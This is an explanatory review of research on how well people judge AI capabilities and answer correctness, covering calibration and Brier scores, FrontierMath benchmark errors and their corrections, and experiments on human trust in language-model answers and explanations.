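# How Well People Estimate the Capabilities and Risks of AI, and Whether Feedback Helps

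## What does it mean for an estimate about an AI system to be calibrated?

Estimates of artificial intelligence (AI) are judgments about what an AI system can do, how often it errs and how much harm it could cause. Ordinary users make them when they decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer. Doctors and programmers make them about work in their own fields, forecasters publish them years ahead, and professional evaluators make them before a company releases a model. Research on how good these estimates are draws on the psychology of confidence, where researchers have compared people's certainty with their accuracy since at least the 1970s, and on weather forecasting, where the standard ways of scoring a probability developed.

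Suppose an evaluator must predict how many of 100 programming tasks a new model will solve. She could give a single number, such as 60. She could give a range with a stated confidence, such as 52 to 68 with 90% confidence. Or she could give the probability of an event, such as a 3% chance that the model solves 70 or more. She then runs the test, and the model solves 75. Her single number was off by 15, her range missed the true value, and the event she gave a 3% chance happened.

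### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the estimates are right, so it has to be judged over many estimates and not from a single result. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the usual standard that claims held with 80% confidence should prove true 80% of the time. They apply it to the confidence that AI models state in their own answers, but it works the same way for people. For ranges, calibration is measured by the hit rate, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. Well-calibrated 90% ranges have a hit rate of 90%, but on general questions people's 90% ranges contain the true value as little as half the time, according to Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*.

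Measuring a hit rate takes a fair number of ranges. Someone whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated will still catch seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, by luck. Five or fewer happens only about once in 600 sets of ten, so that result is real evidence of a problem. Both figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. If one company releases an unexpectedly strong model, ten ranges for ten benchmarks in the same year can all miss together, and those misses are then closer to one independent miss than to ten.

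A person can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of questions right, and a user, Ruth, gives each answer an 80% chance of being correct. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to check. She lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to true claims than to false ones, whatever the average level of confidence.

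The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and higher is worse. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Ruth gets (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on each correct answer and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 on each wrong one, which averages to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

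Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out how the score splits into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the parts starts with grouping the estimates by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of that group that came true. It is zero for a calibrated person, so despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. It is zero for Ruth because she has only one group. Uncertainty is the overall share that came true times the share that didn't, so it depends only on the questions. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is Ruth's entire score.

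Two other users judge the same 100 answers. Omar gives 80 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 72 are right. He gives the other 20 a 40% chance, and 8 are right. Ines sorts the answers into the same two groups but gives the first group 100% and the second 70%.

| User | Stated confidence | Average confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 80% on all 100 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
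| Omar | 90% on 80, 40% on 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Ines | 100% on 80, 70% on 20 | 94% | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.146 |

Ines's average confidence is 14 points higher than her accuracy, so by the simplest measure she is overconfident. She still gets a better Brier score than Ruth, who is perfectly calibrated. A study that reports only calibration would rank Ruth higher, even though only Ines can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

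Another weakness of the simple subtraction is that opposite errors cancel. A user who is 20 points overconfident in a chatbot's answers to hard questions and 20 points underconfident in its answers to an equal number of easy ones scores zero. Expected calibration error, which Michael and colleagues also use, avoids this by sorting estimates into bins by stated confidence and averaging the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. For discrimination, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Ruth's AUC is 50%, the same as guessing. Omar and Ines both have an AUC of 75% because it depends only on the order of their confidence and not on its level.

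### Too low and too sure at the same time

The evaluator underestimated the AI, because her forecast of 60 was below the measured value. This is an error of level. Her range may also have been too narrow, which is an error of certainty. Fixing either error does not fix the other. If she had kept 60 as her best guess but given a 90% range of 35 to 85, the range would have contained the result, but she would still have underestimated the AI by the same amount.

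Her range was too certain because it allowed only for luck, and not for the possibility that she was wrong about how good the model was. If the model had an independent 60% chance of success on every task, luck alone would spread its total over roughly 52 to 68 in nine tests out of ten.

The continuous ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for numerical estimates, penalizes both errors. For every possible total, it takes the probability she gave to a result at or below that total, compares it with what happened (1 if the result was at or below that total, 0 if not), and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. For a single number with no range, it equals the distance from the truth, so "60" scores 15. If her beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 60, the range of 52 to 68 scores about 12.2 and the range of 35 to 85 about 9.0. Had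 the model solved exactly 60, the narrow range would have scored 1.2 and the wide one 3.5, so she would not score well by always giving very wide ranges.

Over many forecasts, the pattern of a forecaster's misses helps show which kind of error she is making. If the true values keep landing above her ranges, her estimates are too low. If they land above and below her ranges about equally, but fall outside more often than her stated confidence implies, her ranges are too narrow.

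People call both of these things overconfidence, along with several others. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the research literature into three meanings, with a school quiz as the running example:

- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five questions out of ten right when he got three. About 64% of the empirical studies they found looked at this.
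- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that you are better than others, like a student who believes she came top when half the class beat her (5% of studies).
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that you know the truth (31% of studies). If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20% of them scored above five, their judgments are overprecise.

The students in the last example are too sure that they did badly. People can also be too sure that an AI system will do badly, which is easy to miss because "overconfident about AI" sounds like "thinks too highly of AI". An evaluator who predicts that a model will solve 60 problems, give or take 8, when it solves 75 is pessimistic about the model and too sure of her own judgment. She might also overestimate herself, by believing that nine in ten of her ranges contain the true value when only five do, and overplace herself,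 by believing that she forecasts better than her colleagues when she doesn't.

Many experiments can't separate these errors. Moore and Healy found that about 74% of the studies of overestimation asked people how confident they were in single answers, where being too certain is the same as overestimating your chance of being right. Similarly, if a user is 90% confident in a chatbot's answers but only 70% of them are right, she could be overrating the chatbot or her own ability to judge its answers. To separate the errors, Moore and Healy asked people to estimate the total score on a set of questions and say how sure they were of that total. The evaluator's range provides the same information.

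Moore and Healy also explain how estimates can be too high or too low without vanity or wishful thinking. After a quiz, people have only a rough sense of how they did, so a sensible estimate lies between that rough sense and what they expected beforehand. On average, they will then overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. Moore and Healy were writing about people's own scores, but the same reasoning should also apply to estimates about AI. If an evaluator expected a model to solve about 40 tasks and a small trial run suggests 80, she might reasonably say 60. If the model really does solve 80, she has underestimated it without any prejudice against AI. When models improve faster than people expected, even reasonable people should therefore underestimate them somewhat. Their ranges should still be wide, because someone who averages an old expectation with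 a noisy trial run has good reason to be unsure.

### What counts as the true value

All these scores compare the estimate with a true value, and there is none to observe for a catastrophe that may never happen. Unlike the length of a river, which is fixed, a model's test result depends on which version of the model someone tested, how hard they tried to get good work out of it, and whether the test itself was correct.

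Models change after release, often under the same name, so an estimate that was right when it was made can later become wrong. OpenAI says in its safety evaluations that the figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the values published at launch.

Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing time, and it can change scores a lot. The research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, its own set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports a score of 25% under the usual limit on how much text the model could produce, and 29% with ten times that limit. Over 32 attempts, the model solved 46% of the problems at least once. The best measure of GPT-5's ability depends on the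 purpose of the estimate. The 29% suits a mathematician who plans to ask once, while a figure closer to 46% suits someone worried about what a patient user could extract, given many tries and a way to check the answers.

Different testers can disagree by more than that. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, Epoch reported 11% for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, while OpenAI's announcement had included a figure of at least 25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps: better software around the model, more computing time, or a different selection of problems. The same page reports that the model Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems in July 2025, but 8 of its 48 attempts had run into connection errors, which Epoch generally marked as wrong answers.

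The test can also be wrong, and FrontierMath is the clearest example. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed its problems, and a program checks each answer against a key. At launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025 Epoch AI cited an original estimate of 7% and adopted 10% as a conservative figure. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on June 12, 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the original 350 problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

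This is a case of experts misjudging their own AI test. They had a random sample to work from, and even their conservative figure was too low by a factor of four. The problem set grew after the launch, so the percentages don't all refer to exactly the same problems, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

The corrections to FrontierMath changed what counts as a good estimate. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that the model scored 35.4% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. In June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* used Epoch's data for the corrected version and put the score at about 75%. The corrections can't explain quite all of the rise. A score of 35.4% matches 17 of the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had kept those 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved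 29 of the 41 that remained, or 71%. Different settings or luck must explain the rest. A forecast of 60% to 85% would have missed the April score by a wide margin but included the June score.

The errors may also explain a good part of what Epoch AI took to be the models' limit. In October 2025 Epoch pooled all its runs of all models on the easier Tiers 1–3 and found that the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It guessed that this share would level off below 70% with further runs, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for models at the time. The 2026 audit then corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%, which is as large as the whole unsolved share. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones need not be the same, since some errors may not have affected the answer.

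Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Correct estimates of which of two models was better would therefore mostly have remained correct, unlike estimates of a model's score.

A checkable question about an AI system has to specify the versions of the model and the test, the tools and computing budget, the number of attempts, and what happens to failed runs. If a study doesn't specify these, some of the error it finds in people's estimates may arise because people were answering different questions. A forecaster who gives a 90% range for a benchmark score also ought to allow for errors in the benchmark itself, which few people would have thought to do for FrontierMath before 2026.

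## How well do people judge whether a model's answer is correct?

Anyone who uses a chatbot has to decide whether to believe its answers, usually with only the text to go on. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. The words in its answer tend to have higher probabilities when the answer is right, but users don't see these probabilities.

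*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this clue reaches the user. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level, and had GPT-4o mini answer trivia questions in a few words. For multiple choice, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four letters added up to 100%. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

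They picked 350 multiple-choice questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, on which the model's confidence ranged roughly evenly from low to high. In the first experiment, 122 American adults recruited through Prolific each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence.

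This produced two sets of probabilities for the same answers, one from people and one from the model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's expected calibration error and the model's. This error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of ratings in each bin. If half the ratings are in a bin with 90% average confidence and 60% accuracy, and the other half are in a bin with 60% average confidence and 50% accuracy, the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The discrimination gap is the difference between people's AUC and the model's.

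| Model and questions | Answers right | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, model | AUC, people | AUC, model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.264 | 0.104 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.291 | 0.154 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.593 | 0.781 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's confidence was off by 26 to 29 points, mostly because it was too high. The calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM2, but only 0.024 for trivia. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, ranging from 0.144 to 0.188. People were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

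The researchers chose many questions on which the model was unsure, but that choice can't explain the whole result. It may account for some of the overconfidence in GPT-4o mini, which got 85% of a larger trivia sample right. A user who expected that normal performance would have been 22 points too confident on the chosen questions. But PaLM2 scored 51% on the full set of multiple-choice questions, almost the same as on the chosen ones, and people's calibration was worst for PaLM2.

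The model's probabilities are also a demanding standard for someone who sees only text, but even a user who could read them would miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUCs for models' confidence on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

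Participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the answers with. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered each question themselves after reading the model's answer, and they chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

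### Length and wording

In a second experiment with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence and length of the model's explanations. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a sentence of about nine words that gave no reasons.

People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, with moderate evidence that the two did not differ.

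The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "not sure" appeared only when that confidence was low. To find out, they reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary explanations | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, ordinary explanations | AUC, matched wording |
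| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure" and "somewhat sure" that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remains. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound either more certain or less certain, gave similar results.

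Matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers. They had a better idea of which of the model's answers to doubt, but they didn't know what to put instead. Outside an experiment, a user with the same doubt could look the answer up.

Researchers can still only guess why the ordinary explanations sound more confident than the probabilities warrant. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that one reason is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overconfident wording and a high risk of overreliance in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, even though models hedge more in Japanese than in English.

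People may catch errors more often in medium-length text than in short or long text, so longer text may not always be more convincing. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, seven of which had a planted error in the conclusion. By their estimates, people caught the error 25% of the time in short texts, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. But there were only two or three errors at each length, and the texts of different lengths were about different questions, so one or two unusually hard questions could produce this pattern. Steyvers and colleagues used a stronger design, because each question appeared at every length.

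### When the stated confidence is wrong

Wording an answer to match the model's confidence helps people judge it only if that confidence is accurate. Michael and colleagues found that models' stated confidence in their answers is too high on average, especially on hard tests, but too low on easy ones.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice such errors. The 126 participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person made a first guess, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The "AI" was a fixed script that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

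After ten practice photos, participants said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people assumed that the stated confidence was accurate.

The participants probably could not have done much better. Nobody told them which practice answers were correct, and people working alone on these photos were right only 65% of the time. Even with full feedback, they would have learned little, because a perfectly calibrated AI that is 80% confident in each of ten answers still gets seven or fewer right about a third of the time.

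Still, the ten-point error affected people's decisions on the next 30 photos. The rate of misuse (accepting wrong advice) was 28% with the well-calibrated AI and 41% with the overconfident one. With the underconfident AI, people rejected more correct advice instead. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. Stating confidence ten points too high or too low reduced the AI's benefit by around 40%.

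A warning didn't recover that loss. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the correct answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described its calibration correctly. Misuse of the overconfident AI fell to 32%, but people also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not reliably different from before. They could have subtracted ten points from each confidence percentage the AI stated, but instead they came to distrust its answers, even though these were exactly as accurate as in the other groups.

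Part of the trouble may be that people disagree about what an AI's "confidence" means. In eight interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

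The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 people, in which confidence labels, percentages and sources had only small effects on how accurate an answer seemed. The effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. "I am not sure" may have had stronger effects in the study by Steyvers and colleagues because each participant saw both confident and hesitant wording over 40 questions, while Warren and colleagues compared separate groups of people.

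Some ways of showing an AI's uncertainty can even make people agree with it more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports this effect when individual words or word fragments were marked as uncertain. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer did not change agreement but made people less sure of their own answers.

### Newer models

Later experiments have used better models than GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with answers from GPT-4o, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, but it also raised agreement with wrong ones. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, and so did contradictions within an explanation. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then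 gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants never learned which answers were wrong, whereas those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) saw the correct answer after every trial.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high-school graduates judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and few of the participants could solve them. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

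| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Overall, people judged 54% to 60% of the answers correctly. For yes-or-no judgments on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this share equals the AUC, so these people did about as well as those who judged GPT-3.5 and PaLM2.

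In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so it helped them tell the two apart. Their overall accuracy was 60%, the same as for people who saw arguments on both sides. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides improve discrimination. People who saw arguments on both sides did accept wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

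People can still spot some errors by newer models. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some of which the researchers had instructed the models to make up. People rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the true ones. But they gave no more credit to answers from a system that declined some questions than to answers from one that never declined, even though a system that sometimes declines may be answering only when it has good grounds.

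People may also judge an answer by its conclusion more than its argument. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), users' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. This leaves them exposed to well-presented errors on subjects they know too little about to have their own verdict.

The discrimination gap probably still exists with newer models, although none of these later experiments compared people's judgments with the model's internal confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did. It is much less clear whether people still overestimate accuracy in everyday use, because Kim, Palod, Friedman and their colleagues each made about half of the answers in their experiments correct, and current models get far more than half of ordinary questions right.

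### What higher accuracy does to the gap

A better model can close the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the user gets no better at judging its answers. Suppose someone is 80% confident on average, regardless of the model. If 55% of the model's answers are right, she is overconfident by 25 points. If a new version gets 80% right, her average confidence matches its accuracy, and if the next gets 95% right, she is underconfident by 15 points. Her confidence may well lag like this if she bases it on how older models performed. Higher accuracy also limits how overconfident people can be. If a model is right 95% of the time, nobody can be overconfident about it by more than five points on average.

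Steyvers and colleagues' results fit this pattern. People's calibration error was smallest for the most accurate model and largest for the least accurate, while their AUC hardly changed. However, these are only three data points, and the most accurate model was also tested on a different kind of question.

The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters in a different way as models improve. Suppose a user accepts 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as the people who saw the full reasoning traces did, and these rates stay the same as the model gets better.

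| Model's accuracy | Accepted answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are right | User's judgments that are correct | Correct if she accepts everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 42% | 35% | 61% | 50% |
| 80% | 15% | 68% | 69% | 80% |
| 95% | 4% | 91% | 74% | 95% |

With the weakest model, her judgment is useful. With the best model, nine out of ten answers she rejects are right, so she would be correct more often if she accepted everything. But she would then also accept every error, which is a poor policy if one wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than many needless checks.

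These acceptance rates probably won't hold for real users. People may accept more answers, right or wrong, as they get used to a reliable model, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Measuring this takes many judgments, because someone who judges 40 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time will see only about two wrong ones. Palod and colleagues used an even split of right and wrong answers partly because, with a near-perfect model, people who trust every answer look as if they are judging well.

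## How do people infer what a model can do from what they have seen?

Nobody can try a chatbot on every task before relying on it. A lawyer who has seen it summarize two contracts well has to guess whether it would also notice a missing clause, and she decides what to use it for based on that guess.

People have expectations of a chatbot before they have any evidence of what it can do. When 45 people rated 26 prompts typed into an unnamed chatbot, they had the highest expectations for questions about simple facts, such as the capital of Portugal, and the lowest for opening files on their computer and remembering earlier conversations. The chatbot's appearance (plain, technical or handwritten) made little difference. Only some chatbots can open files and remember conversations, so the same expectation can be right for one chatbot and wrong for another.

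### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They describe these predictions with a "human generalization function", which gives the probability a person assigns to the model answering question B correctly after seeing how it answered question A.

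In one survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, after which they could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 in MMLU and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because language models had done poorly on them. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates.

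For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives them no reason to revise their estimate for an arithmetic question. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. On new pairs, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones, with BERT's predicted chance of a changed estimate averaging 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

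Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well they matched people's expectations. For 500 pairs of questions, they used BERT to estimate *b*, the probability a person would assign to the model answering the second question correctly, and checked whether it did. A right answer earned *b* points and a wrong one earned α(1 − *b*), where α is the harm of relying on a wrong answer divided by the benefit of relying on a right one. They then divided the total by the highest possible total. A person should rely on the model only if their confidence in its answer is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

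| Model | 50% confidence needed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted most. An example in the paper shows how this can happen. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user asks the first model only arithmetic questions, but after seeing the second solve a multivariable problem, she trusts it with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, she gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones from the first model, and 200 right and 100 wrong from the second. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she is worse off with the second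 model, even though it can do everything the first can.

The logic is sound, but the measured reversal is slight. At the 99% level, nearly all the weight falls on the wrong answers, so the score is roughly how much people would have doubted them. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so whichever model wrote a wrong answer, people would have given it a bit over a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4 came last, but with only 500 pairs per model, the margin could well be luck. Someone who needs to be 99% sure wouldn't act on a belief of 60%, so the scores don't show that cautious users would have come to harm. The models are also long outdated, but it is still true that a model's value depends partly on whether people can guess where it fails.

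### Failing at something easy

People may judge an AI much as a teacher judges a pupil. Suppose a strong pupil gets 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 10%. The weak pupil is ten times as likely to miss an easy question (20% against 2%), but less than twice as likely to miss a hard one (90% against 50%). Missing an easy question is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness than missing a hard one. Solving a hard question is strong evidence of ability, because the strong pupil is five times as likely to do it.

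Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply this reasoning to AI and use human difficulty as the measure of what is easy. They call this human projection and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If 80% of people miss a question and the AI would miss it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5, who weights the two rates equally, expects the AI to miss it half the time. Inferring that an AI is weak because it missed a question people find easy is sound when the same questions are hard for people and for the AI. Otherwise, missing that question may be no worse a sign than missing one people find hard.

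In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, but it missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for people.

A group of 911 people then predicted how often ChatGPT would answer a sample of these questions correctly. Their average prediction was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated ChatGPT on the questions that were easiest for humans, predicting about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, predicting 65%. These errors cancelled out in the average.

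In the next part of the experiment, people predicted ChatGPT's success on a hard question, saw it pass or fail a different question, and predicted again. As expected, seeing it fail an easy question lowered estimates more than seeing it fail a hard one, by about 5 percentage points in the paper's regression. Seeing it pass a hard question raised estimates about 13 points more than seeing it pass an easy one. The same pattern was stronger among people predicting another person's answers.

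The participants didn't know how an AI works, so they reasonably guessed at first that tasks that are hard for people would also be hard for it. They couldn't have learned from a single failure that this was a bad guess for this model.

With more evidence, many people correct this error. In a later experiment, 117 people chose either an AI or a random person to answer each of 60 math problems, and learned after each one whether their choice had got it right. The AI solved 66% of both the grade-school and the high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. According to the theory, someone who projects fully can never settle on this strategy, because once she sees the AI beat people on hard problems, she concludes that it is more able and gives it the easy ones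 too.

Some participants did that. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and appeared to type its answers, 34% ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the instructions called it a black box. But 55% of the first group and 73% of the second made the best choice, so most people didn't follow the all-or-nothing pattern even when the AI seemed human. There is also some doubt about the improvement from 55% to 73%, because in a first sample of 309 people the black-box description reduced overuse but didn't make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux thought people had misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so they labelled the problems by school level and ran the experiment again.

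Their last experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions by choosing from answers that humans have checked. When it fails, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, which is an understandable mistake, or recommend a brand of baby food, which isn't. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the other half saw ones that weren't. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally unhelpful.

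The chatbot Dewey's stranger mistakes lowered people's estimates of its accuracy 80% more than its other mistakes did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Both groups had judged the same chatbot, so at least one group's estimate changed by the wrong amount. Only about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other went on to use Dewey.

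In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux drew a lesson for developers from this. They could train a model to give as many good answers as possible while putting extra weight on avoiding the mistakes that most damage people's trust. This would make people's estimates of the model's abilities more accurate only if those estimates were too low to begin with.

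### A test with ten examples

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same reaction to easy failures and registered their hypotheses in advance. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex.

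Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what that chance was worth to them. For example, someone who expected to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

| Hypothesis | Result | Held? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More errors lower bids | 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors | Yes |
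| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | 23 against 25 cents, which could be chance | No |
| This difference is larger after several errors | No sign of it | No |
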